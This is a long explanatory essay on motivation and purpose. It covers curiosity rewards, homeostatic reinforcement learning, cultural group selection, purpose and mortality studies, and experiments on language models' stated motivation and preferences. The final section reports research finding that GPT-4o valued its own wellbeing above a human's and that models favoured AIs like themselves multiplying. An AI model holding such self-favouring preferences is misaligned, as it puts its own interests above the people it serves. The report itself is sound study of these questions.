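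The method improved results by about three points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a similar bonus for unlikely reasoning steps. Its model learns by comparing several of its own answers, so it learns little if they are all alike.

It is debatable whether any of this is curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, say that it is not. Schmidhuber is one of them, and they want to keep the word for systems like those he first described. On their definition, a curious agent:

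- predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions;
- improves those predictions from what it observes;
- chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them;
- keeps what it has learned after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once.

An agent that does open-ended research must also choose for itself what to investigate.

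The bonus for unlikely answers fails the first item on this list because it depends on the model's own words and not on how anything outside responds. But Dai and colleagues also train several estimators, each on a different sample of the model's attempts, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn. The model gets a bonus where the estimators disagree. Since the reward comes from the checker, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about how something outside the model will respond. This second bonus therefore rewards more than variety in the model's output, although the checker gives the model very little to be curious about.

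Amayuelas and colleagues argue more generally that raising the randomness of a language model's choices or giving it more documents changes its output but not the model, because developers fix its parameters before it is put to use. They concede that a model's predictions can improve as it reads more within a conversation, and that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But its actions are normally aimed at the task rather than at improving its predictions, and the improvement disappears once the text is gone.

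The condition that an agent choose actions in order to learn seems right, and it suggests a good test. If two actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, much as monkeys preferred the symbol that told them how much water was coming. The condition that the agent keep what it has learned is less convincing. A person with amnesia who forgets every conversation within minutes can still be curious about what is in a parcel. Lasting memory makes curiosity more useful but doesn't seem to be part of it.

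Amayuelas and colleagues name a few systems built around language models in which the agent chooses its next action based on what it expects to learn. AutoDiscovery, for example, records a model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and directs its search towards hypotheses where the change is large. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its surroundings behave. Its designers found that rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, which was hard to estimate. People still supply the data or describe the world in which these systems look for surprises.

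### Rewards from the needs of a body

Curiosity rewards have nothing to do with whether the agent stays in working order. In 2011 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected reward with bodily needs by reviving Hull's idea that reward is the reduction of a drive. The programmer gives the agent some internal variables, such as water and energy, and a set point for each. The drive D is the distance between the variables and their set points, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces it:

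r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose D is the straight-line distance, the square root of (water deficit)² + (food deficit)². One drink reduces the water deficit by 1.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward for a drink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 → 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 3 → 2 | 5 − 4.47 = 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 4.12 − 4 = 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 → −1 | 4 − 4.12 = −0.12 |

The homeostatic reward formula gives a drink a larger reward when the agent is thirstier, a smaller one when it is also very hungry, and a negative one when it has had enough. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists effects of this kind among the behavioural properties of homeostatic rewards. Most programs give the same reward for a drop of water however much the agent has drunk.

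The agent gains nothing by making itself thirsty in order to earn the reward for drinking. Letting the water deficit rise from 0 to 1, with no hunger, earns −1, and drinking then earns +1, for a total of 0. If later rewards count for less, with γ at 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. This is the idea behind a result that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* restates: an agent that maximises rewards of this kind also minimises its deviation from the set points.

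Under the simple formula, an agent that had eaten too much would work to get back down to its set point. But a sated animal does not try to return to the edge of hunger, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out. The paper offers a version of the formula that counts only shortfalls.

Homeostatic rewards also have the same weakness as Hull's theory. Harlow's monkeys worked at puzzles that met no bodily need, and an agent with only these rewards would have no reason to do so. A programmer can add a curiosity reward, but must then decide how much weight to give it. Singh and colleagues had to search thousands of reward functions to find that kind of balance.

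*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot express every goal. For example, a robot on a circular track might have the goal of always going the same way round, no matter which way. If its reward depends only on its position and direction, and makes both directions equally good everywhere, then going back and forth is rewarded as much as going round. Letting the reward also depend on the robot's last move fixes this. But Amir and colleagues think that living creatures typically have no fixed reward function for a designer to copy, because what counts as a good outcome depends on what they are after at the time. The paper instead defines a goal as a ranking of the courses that experience might take.

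### Machines that can break

A set point is only a number, so a programmer could give a robot a temperature set point high enough to melt its circuits. The robot would pursue that temperature as persistently as a safe one. The formula alone therefore gives the robot a target but doesn't ensure that the target is good for it.

The self-protecting robots that Man and Damasio proposed in 2019 would address this. They would have soft bodies that could be damaged, with sensors throughout, and Man and Damasio thought such robots might develop something like feelings. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which builds on their proposal, defines a body as vulnerable if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it, so that self-care gets harder as the body deteriorates. Thirst in Singh and colleagues' grid world is a mild case, because a thirsty agent can't eat. A robot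 vacuum cleaner that works as well at 20% charge as at 90% isn't vulnerable in this sense until its battery is empty.

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a simple version in 2022 with a neural network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. Its classifications affected how fast it could learn, so accurate classifications were useful to it. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. But its designers could undo anything that happened to it by restarting the program.

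*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* applies the idea to pairs of simulated agents, each with its own body to maintain. Agents helped a partner in need when the partner's condition directly affected their own, but not when they could only observe it. This resembles caring in one respect, since people can also know that someone is in trouble without being moved to help. However, the agents helped because the programmers had made the partner's distress raise their own drive, and they would have helped any object connected to them in the same way.

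These experiments show that a machine with needs can weigh one against another, stop when it has had enough, and learn faster when its own working order is at risk. Gaurav Suri thinks that organising behaviour in this way may be most of what motivation is. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, he points to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to food when it is hungry. He doubts that the worm feels anything like human hunger, and argues that in people too the feeling may accompany motivated action without causing it. If so, machines could act in a motivated way without feeling anything.

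The worm is good evidence that a creature can have something like motivation without rich feelings. It is weaker evidence that motivation needs no feeling at all because, as Suri allows, nobody knows whether the worm has some faint experience. His conclusion is also about action, while people who deny that machines care are usually thinking of feeling, or of the fact that an animal can die.

It is hard to see how an experiment of this kind could settle whether a machine needs something real to lose. A robot whose battery is permanently ruined if it runs flat could be simulated exactly, battery included. The learning program in each could receive the same numbers and make the same choices until the real battery fails and the simulated one can be reset. People who think caring depends on how the control system works should say the same about both machines, while those who think it requires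 a real risk will say that at most the robot cares. Nothing either machine does will prove the second group wrong.

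## Whether shared meaning helps groups and people survive

The agents in these simulations lived alone or in pairs, but people learn much of what they live for from one another. The evolutionary argument includes this social learning in its third step, which is that shared meaning helped human groups last, much as desires helped individual creatures reproduce.

This step combines two claims. One is that groups whose members share beliefs, rules and purposes last longer or grow faster than other groups. The other is that people with a sense of purpose live longer or have more children. Either could be true without the other. For example, the Shakers, an American religious sect, shared a purpose that led them to give up sex, so members had no more children. That purpose has still kept the group going for more than two centuries, through recruiting converts and taking in orphans.

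### How cooperators can lose in every group and still gain overall

Living by a shared purpose often means giving something up for other people. If some members of a group put food into a common store and others only take it out, the free-riders do better than the cooperators, so one might expect natural selection to eliminate cooperation.

In the early 1970s George Price found an equation that shows when competition between groups can prevent this. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies it to groups that grow faster when their members do better on average. Its two-level form is

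w̄Δp = Cov(wⱼ, pⱼ) + E[wⱼΔpⱼ]

p is the proportion of cooperators in the whole population, and Δp is how much it changes in one generation. For each group j, pⱼ is the proportion of cooperators and wⱼ is the average number of offspring per member, while w̄ is that average for the whole population. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring. The second is the average change in the proportion of cooperators within groups, and it is negative if free-riders have more offspring than the cooperators in their group.

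Suppose there are two groups of ten. Everyone has one offspring, plus half an offspring for each cooperator in their group, minus one if they cooperate themselves. Children behave as their parents did and stay in the same group.

| | Cooperators now | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per free-rider | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
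| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both groups | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Cooperators' share of the population rises even though it falls within each group, because group A grows much faster. The first term of the equation is 0.36 and the second is −0.16, which add up to 0.20. Dividing this by the average of three offspring gives a rise of about 0.067 in the cooperators' share, from 50% to 56.7%.

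The gain is temporary. Free-riders still do better than cooperators within both groups, and they will eventually take over unless something keeps the groups different from each other.

Biologists measure this difference with a number called F_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if everyone in a group is alike but the groups differ. In the example it is 0.36. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends a rule from the anthropologist Alan Rogers for working out how much difference is enough. In the example's terms, cooperation spreads if

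c/b < F_ST/(1 − F_ST)

The cost c is how much worse a cooperator does than a free-rider in the same group, which is 1. The benefit b is how much better off the average member is in a group of cooperators than in a group of free-riders, which is 5 − 1 = 4. F_ST must therefore be above 0.2.

### Why culture can meet the condition more easily than genes

Neighbouring human groups differ very little genetically, because people move between them and have children there. If only 1% of genetic variation lies between groups (an F_ST of 0.01), genes for helping the group can spread only if the group gains 99 times what the helper loses. Few kinds of cooperation are likely to bring so large a benefit.

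Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have argued that learned differences between groups can last even when genes mix. A woman who marries into another village brings her genes with her, but she may take up the village's customs, and her children almost certainly will. Villagers also punish people who break the rules, which makes free-riding less attractive, so people give up less by cooperating. And a group's customs can disappear without the group dying out, because its members can join a more successful group or copy it.

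Some evidence suggests that cultural differences between groups are large enough for cultural group selection. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compared 759 people from several ethnic groups in Kenya on 49 cultural traits. Between ethnic groups, F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. By Rogers's rule, the benefit would have to be between about four and ten times the cost, which is demanding but believable. Between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, F_ST was only 0.002 to 0.058, so the benefit would have to be at least 16 times the cost. If cultural group selection has operated here, it should have favoured cooperation within the ethnic group more than within the clan. People were also more willing to cooperate with members of groups whose norms were similar to their own. The theory predicts this, although people might trust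 those who resemble them for other reasons.

A high F_ST shows only that group selection could happen, because groups can differ greatly in ways that don't affect which of them lasts. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework* calculates F_ST for 44 practices among grape growers in three regions of California and treats the result as only a first step.

The process may also be slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often small societies broke up or died out. They concluded that a custom would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is fast for genetic evolution but too slow to explain many historical changes.

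Culture might also have changed human nature. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* describes a simulation in which individuals could inherit a capacity to internalise their group's norms, so that they came to care about them. In a typical run, this capacity evolved over about 1,200 generations. The groups then came to differ widely in how much their members cooperated, although they remained genetically similar, and cooperation rose sharply. Like the simulation of creatures that learned to drink, this one shows what selection can do under the programmers' assumptions, but it doesn't show what selection did in our ancestors.

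### The case against group selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case against these ideas in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. Natural selection can explain apparent design that nobody intended because genes copy themselves accurately over many generations and vary at random, regardless of what would be useful. Groups don't copy themselves in the same way. An empire that conquers its neighbours gets bigger, but it doesn't have offspring, and people deliberately devised many of the customs that helped it win. Pinker thinks calling this "selection" adds little to an ordinary historical account.

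A defender can reply that Price's equation only requires differences between groups that persist long enough to affect which groups grow, not accurate copies or random variation. That seems right, but it means the theory explains less than natural selection does. If a prophet designs a religion to hold his followers together and it does, selection may explain why the religion is still around, but the prophet's intentions explain much of how it works.

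Pinker also argued that people who make sacrifices for a group often act for selfish reasons, such as their reputation, or under pressure. This point matters more for claims about meaning, because an army that shoots deserters may defeat one that doesn't, whether or not its soldiers believe in the cause. So when a cooperative group outlasts its rivals, we can't assume that a shared purpose was responsible.

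Other critics prefer the theory of kin selection, which W. D. Hamilton developed in the 1960s. On this theory, a costly act can spread if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the individual, b is now the total benefit the act gives to others, and r is how closely related they are to the individual. Many biologists regard the two theories as different ways of doing the same sums. In the example above, one cooperator adds half an offspring for each of ten people, counting itself, for a total of 5. F_ST plays the part of r, so the rule gives 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. Cooperation again spreads only if F_ST is above 0.2.

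If the math is the same, this dispute is mostly about which description is more useful. For learned traits, r has to measure similarity in customs rather than common ancestry. Someone who accepts that can describe the process as kin selection and still agree with Boyd, Richerson and Henrich about what happened.

### Whether other apes share goals

Shared purposes can hold a group together only if its members can share them. Two people walking to the same station each have the goal of getting there. If they have agreed to meet there, they also have a goal together, and each can complain if the other doesn't turn up. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the ability to have goals together "shared intentionality". As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains, it includes joint attention, in which people attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so. Tomasello has argued that children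 have shared intentionality and great apes do not.

In a 2006 study, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play simple games with toddlers and young chimpanzees and then suddenly stop. The toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, but the chimpanzees did not. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* reports that the chimpanzees invented a version of the task they could do alone.

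*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes another experiment, by Shona Duguid and colleagues. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas, which they like much more, appeared a few metres away. Getting the bananas took both animals, and whoever left lost the raisins because a door locked behind them. Almost every time, one chimpanzee simply went and the other followed. They did much worse when a barrier kept them from easily seeing each other. Children often made a noise or gestured over the barrier before leaving, but the chimpanzees never did.

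More recent studies make the contrast less clear. Some chimpanzees have gestured to bring a partner back to a task, and *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* reports behaviour in bonobos and chimpanzees that might be an attempt to restart a game. Apes may also be most likely to communicate when one knows something the other needs to know, and not every experiment created that situation.

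A test for shared intention can also be too strict. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people share an intention when each understands their part in a common plan. Bratman offers this as one way to share an intention, not the only one. A small child who goes to the station to meet a relative may only be following a parent, but it seems natural to say the family is going there together. A test that excluded chimpanzees for not understanding the whole plan might exclude the child too.

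These experiments support the claim that humans are unusually inclined to form joint goals, but they don't show that groups with this inclination outlasted others. An ape that could arrange to fetch the bananas would eat better than one that couldn't, so ordinary selection between individuals might be enough to explain the inclination. It might also explain the alarm calls in the signalling game, where a common code benefited each player.

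### Communes that lasted

A more direct test is to compare groups that did and didn't last. People founded hundreds of communes in nineteenth-century America, some religious and others based on secular ideals such as socialism. They relied on members to work for the common good, so free-riders could ruin them. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 of these communes and found that in any given year a religious commune was about four times as likely to survive as a secular one.

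Costly signalling theory offers an explanation. Many communes required members to give up things like alcohol, meat, private property or contact with outsiders. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *My spiritual journey part 5*, gives the example of a painful initiation ceremony, which nobody would go through unless they meant to stay. Such demands keep out people who would join only for the benefits. Wilson points out that the theory isn't about religion as such. If religious communes last longer, it should be because they demand more, and more demanding communes should also last longer among religious and secular communes alike.

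In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) compared the rules and rituals that 83 communes imposed with how long the communes lasted. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones, and the more demanding religious communes lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no clear difference.

Only half of the theory's prediction was therefore right. Perhaps sacrifices hold a group together only if members think there is a sacred reason for making them, in which case shared meaning would partly explain why the group lasts. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued instead that members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promises, while a religious commune can promise its main reward after death, where living members can't check. Shared beliefs would still have helped the group last, but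 because members couldn't test them, not because they gave life a purpose.

These are also historical records, not an experiment. A flourishing commune may have been able to demand more of its members, and founders who chose strict rules probably differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, came closer to an experiment by testing members of religious and secular kibbutzim, Israeli collective communities. They told two anonymous members of the same kibbutz that they shared access to an envelope of 100 shekels, and each decided how much to ask for. If the requests totaled more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise each kept what they had asked for, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and split it equally between the two members. A member who left a shekel in the envelope therefore got 0.75 back, losing 0.25, and the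 other member gained 0.75.

Religious men cooperated more than religious women or secular men and women, and the religious men who attended communal prayer more often were more cooperative. Orthodox Judaism expects men, but not women, to pray together every day. Since the women lived in the same communities and presumably had much the same beliefs, the result suggests that doing things together matters more for cooperation than sharing beliefs. But more cooperative men might also be more willing to attend prayers.

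### Belief in watchful gods

Members of groups much larger than a commune often deal with strangers, and the psychologist Ara Norenzayan thinks religion helped to solve the extra problem this creates. *Religion and Morality* explains his view that people in small communities can see who is cheating, while people in large ones can cheat anonymously. Belief in a god who watches everyone and punishes wrongdoing would discourage cheating, so societies with this belief could have grown larger and spread it.

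Researchers tested part of this in eight communities in places including Siberia, Fiji and Tanzania. *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* describes the data from 591 people. In the main game, each person sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die that had three sides of one colour and three of another. One cup might be for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled the die. One colour meant the coin should go in the chosen cup, and the other colour meant it should go in the other cup.

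Players could easily cheat because nobody else knew which cup they had chosen. Honest players should put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so a group that gives strangers much less must include some cheats. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues reported that people gave more to distant strangers of their own religion if they thought their god knew people's thoughts and actions and punished wrongdoing.

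This is a correlation, and it concerns fairness only towards people of the same faith. That limit fits group selection quite well, because a belief that made people equally generous to rival groups would give their own group no advantage.

The moral content of the belief may matter less. *Gods are watching and so what?* looked at similar games in up to 15 cultures to test whether people played more fairly if they thought their god cared about morality. It found no direct effect that was reliable across cultures. So if these beliefs do help, it may be because people fear punishment rather than because they share a purpose in life.

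Experiments on living people can't tell us whether belief in moralising gods came before large societies. In 2019 a team led by Harvey Whitehouse tried to find out with Seshat, a database of past societies. They compared 414 societies from the last 10,000 years and reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become complex. If so, belief in them can't have been what made the societies grow.

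Bret Beheim and other critics then found that most of the entries about moralising gods were missing, and that the analysis had treated missing entries as evidence that the belief was absent. This is a serious mistake because small societies often had no writing. If a society believed in a punishing god for a thousand years before anyone there learned to write, the database would show no moralising god until writing arrived, by which time the society would probably be large. When the critics treated the missing entries differently, the result no longer held, and the original team retracted the paper in 2021.

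In later analyses with revised data, the team again concluded that moralising gods had not driven the growth of complex societies, and gave more weight to warfare and farming. The dispute continues. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, treats the 2019 study as the most visible example of the risks of basing so much research on one shared dataset.

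In 2015, Joseph Watts and colleagues used a different method, studying 96 Austronesian cultures, from Madagascar to Easter Island, and using the family tree of their languages to infer which features came first. Belief in supernatural punishment, for example by ancestors or local spirits, tended to come before political complexity, but belief in a supreme moralising god did not. *Pulotu*, which describes the database behind this work, notes that people on all sides of these debates have often relied on hand-picked examples. The Austronesian result improves on that, although it comes from one family of cultures.

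Overall, the evidence that shared beliefs help people to cooperate is fairly good. The evidence that moralising gods made large societies possible is weak.

### Purpose and the risk of death

Much larger studies support the claim about individuals. Most of them report a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups of people. A hazard ratio of 0.9 means that at any given time the first group is dying at 90% of the rate of the second.

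Angelina Sutin and her colleagues published the largest analysis of sense of purpose and risk of death in July 2026. According to Inc. Russia, it combined 25 samples with 488,765 people, of whom 48,928 died during up to 32 years of follow-up. People with a stronger sense of purpose had about a 30% lower risk of death. After the team allowed for exercise, smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, the hazard ratio was 0.85. Allowing for symptoms of depression brought it to 0.91. The results varied a lot between samples.

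The largest single study, by Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues (2024), found a similar result. It followed 153,505 members of UK Biobank, a British health research project, for up to six years. Each standard deviation of meaning in life, roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth, was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 0.87. After controlling for social circumstances, illness and behaviour, the ratio was 0.91.

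Some studies report much bigger differences, partly because they compare people at the extremes. *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults* (Alimujiang et al., 2019) covered 6,985 Americans over 50. People with the lowest sense of purpose died at 3.15 times the rate of those with the highest. The figure was still 2.43 after the researchers adjusted for other aspects of psychological wellbeing.

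But dying people may lose their sense of purpose *because* they are dying. One statement on the usual questionnaire is "I enjoy making plans for the future and working to make them a reality." Someone with advanced heart failure might well disagree with it and might die soon afterwards.

Sias and Turtle (2026), in *The importance of baseline health in linking life purpose to longevity*, tested this possibility on 5,953 people from the same survey. They reasoned that if illness explained the link, it should weaken in two situations. One is when researchers measure health better, for instance by testing people's lungs and grip and not just asking whether they have a chronic disease. The other is when researchers ignore deaths in the first few years, which removes many of the people who were already seriously ill. These are the hazard ratios for people with the lowest sense of purpose, compared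 with the highest:

| Deaths in | No measure of health | Basic measures | Better measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–4 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.77 |
| Years 5–8 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| Years 9–12 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The link weakened in both situations. In the last four years, the people with the least purpose died at a slightly lower rate, though chance could easily explain the difference. By contrast, good lung function predicted survival about as well in years 9 to 12 as in years 1 to 4.

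These figures don't prove that purpose has no effect. The estimates are imprecise, and the 1.20 is compatible with anything from a 34% lower death rate to one more than twice as high. Purpose might also lengthen life by keeping people healthy, in which case controlling for health would hide some of its effect. But Sias and Turtle point out that this benefit would have to vanish within a few years, which would be odd if it came from something like better habits.

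The 2026 meta-analysis also checked for reverse causation by leaving out people who died within a year. A year is probably too short, because many people live for several years with the illness that eventually kills them.

Studies that begin in middle age are more informative, since fewer of the participants are already dying. Piiroinen, Tuomainen and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningfulness and mortality*, followed 2,315 Finnish men, aged 42 to 60 at the start, for an average of 25 years. After adjustment for 12 other risk factors, the third who found life least meaningful had a hazard ratio for death of 1.14. Hill and Turiano (2014), in *Purpose in Life as a Predictor of Mortality across Adulthood*, found that in an American sample with an average age of 47, people with more purpose lived longer whatever their age. But *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* cites a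 five-year study of 1,361 older Americans that found no link between meaning in life and mortality, and suggests that meaning and purpose may be different things.

I think the headline figures overstate the effect of purpose on lifespan. A small effect is plausible, but a large one is not well supported.

### Purpose and the number of children

Selection favours traits that increase the number of surviving descendants, so even a large effect on lifespan would not fully support the evolutionary argument. Most of the people in these studies were past the age of having children. A long life can still affect fitness, because grandparents can help their grandchildren survive, but none of these studies measured that.

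Far fewer researchers have asked whether a sense of purpose leads people to have children. Kim and Hicks (2015), in *Happiness begets children?*, come closest. They used survey data on the wellbeing of 4,963 Americans in the mid-1990s and on how many children they had then and about ten years later. One of their measures was psychological wellbeing, an average of six scales that included purpose in life. People who scored higher on this measure went on to have slightly more children, even after Kim and Hicks allowed for age, sex, income and the number of children they already had.

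Psychological wellbeing explained only an extra 0.1% of the variation in how many children people had. The effect disappeared when Kim and Hicks took account of whether people were later married or in a relationship, which suggests that people with higher wellbeing had more children because they were more likely to have a partner. When psychological wellbeing and life satisfaction were put into the same analysis, neither had a clear effect of its own, so the study can't show that purpose matters separately from being happy.

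The study may have underestimated the effect, because the average participant was 46 at the start and had probably finished having children. Among younger participants, psychological wellbeing was a somewhat better predictor. Even so, contraception lets people choose how many children to have in a way our distant ancestors could not, so a modern survey is weak evidence of what selection favoured in the past.

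Children may also give people a sense of purpose, so simply comparing parents with non-parents would be misleading. A large European study, described in The Star's *Being parents doesn't make people happier* (2025), suggests that having children makes life more meaningful but not necessarily happier.

Shared meaning probably influences family size more than a private sense of purpose does. The Amish have far more children than other Americans, and their religion encourages early marriage and large families. The Shakers' religion required celibacy. The behavior that a group's beliefs encourage seems to affect family size more than the amount of purpose those beliefs provide.

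### Adaptation or by-product

The claim about groups is therefore better supported than the claim about individuals. There is a workable theory of how cultural group selection could operate, cultural differences in at least one region are large enough for it, and religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. But much of this evidence is about cooperation, ritual and fear of punishment. Shared purpose is one possible reason why these things help a group, and nobody has separated its effect from those of the other possible reasons.

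A trait is an adaptation if selection favoured it because of what it does. It is a by-product if it is a side effect of something else, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. Whether meaning is an adaptation or a by-product probably depends on what "meaning" refers to.

The ability to form joint goals is the best candidate for a biological adaptation. It appears early in children, it is much weaker in our closest relatives, and it clearly benefits anyone who hunts or gathers food with others. It could have evolved without group selection.

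Particular systems of belief are too recent and too varied to be biological adaptations, but some may be cultural ones, meaning that they spread because they helped the groups that held them. The model of norms described above also allows for an intermediate case, in which people first evolved a tendency to conform because copying the majority is a good way to learn, and this tendency later came to support cooperation. Biologists call this an exaptation, a trait that selection favoured for one reason and that later became useful for another.

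The *feeling* that one's life has a purpose looks more like a by-product. Creatures that can plan far ahead, think about themselves and care what their group values might inevitably ask what their lives are for, whether or not asking helped them to reproduce. *Happiness appears to lead to a sense of purpose* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which happier people were more likely to develop a sense of purpose later, while people with a purpose did not become happier. This fits the idea that a sense of purpose is partly a result of life going well. It is not strong evidence that the feeling is a by-product, because natural selection could have favoured the feeling for helping people to raise children, even if it did not make them happier.

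If the feeling of purpose is a by-product, people don't have it because it helped their ancestors survive. A machine's lack of such ancestors would then be a poor reason to think it could never have a purpose, though it might still lack whatever produces the feeling in people.

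## What controlled tests on language models show about motivation

People usually learn what others want by asking them, and anyone can ask a language model how much it wants to do something. The answer, like Claude's list of wants, proves little by itself, but experimenters can test whether such answers are stable and whether they predict what the model does.

### Asking models how motivated they are

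In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,305 tasks, from explaining a piece of code to counting from one to a billion. They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral. All five came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

Before each task, the experimenters asked the model to rate its motivation on a scale from 0 to 100 (though the prompts set the minimum at 1). The ratings were stable when the experimenters asked again in a new session, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. For every model except Llama, the two sets differed by only about five points. The type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings, with coding tasks near the top and repetitive ones near the bottom.

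The models then did the tasks, and GPT-4o graded the results on seven criteria. Correlations between motivation ratings and overall grades ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the experimenters asked about motivation. Even at 0.41, the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in grades.

The ratings may also partly measure ability. Some tasks were illegal or required a body, and when models explained very low ratings, they often used words like "capable", "physical" and "illegal". A model asked to do something it can't do will probably report low motivation and also get a low grade. Confidence in being able to do a task correlated with motivation at 0.78. Comparing tasks that a model can do equally well would be more informative.

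In another experiment, the models saw two tasks and were told to choose one and do it, but the experimenters stopped them before they started. Each model made every choice twice. When it picked the same task both times, that task's rating from a separate session was on average 12 points higher than the other's. When it switched, the two ratings did not reliably differ. So the ratings predict choices, but only weakly. The chosen task had the higher rating about 58% of the time, though ties may have lowered this figure.

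The experimenters also added lines to the prompts to raise or lower motivation. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| What the added line told the model | Motivation before the task | Overall grade (1–7) | Length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | 5.8 | 512 |
| The task is meaningless | 67 | 5.2 | 305 |
| Trying hard is futile | 86 | 5.5 | 482 |
| Success will earn $1,000 | 92 | 5.5 | 461 |
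| Failure will bring punishment | 96 | 5.3 | 391 |

Calling a task meaningless lowered both self-rated motivation and performance in all the models. With GPT-4o, promising money or threatening punishment raised the ratings but made the work worse. The threat had an even larger effect on Llama, raising its average rating from 68 to 85 while its grade fell from 5.3 to 3.8. If the ratings measured something that makes a model try harder, raising them should usually have improved the work. These results suggest that a prompt can affect a model's reported motivation and the quality of its work separately. They don't prove that the ratings measure nothing, since people also sometimes do worse under pressure.

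Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models behave *as if* they have motivation, but make no claim about an inner state. Their conclusion seems fair for these five models' ratings and choices, but less so for their effort.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Researchers can also study what a model prefers without asking about motivation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

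They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², because a model may not choose the same way every time. The probability that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1, another outcome has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If the averages were equal, it would choose each half the time.

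Such values can't fit well if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. These models also tended to value situations according to their likely outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

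The models had some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. Even animals don't want fitness itself, so it would be odd if the models did. Mazeika and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

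Critics doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. Someone who would rather have £100 than a theatre ticket should also prefer £200 to the ticket. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for this by taking 100 of the original outcomes and writing three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

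| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved consistency more than size did. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which is evidence against the claim that coherence increases with scale.

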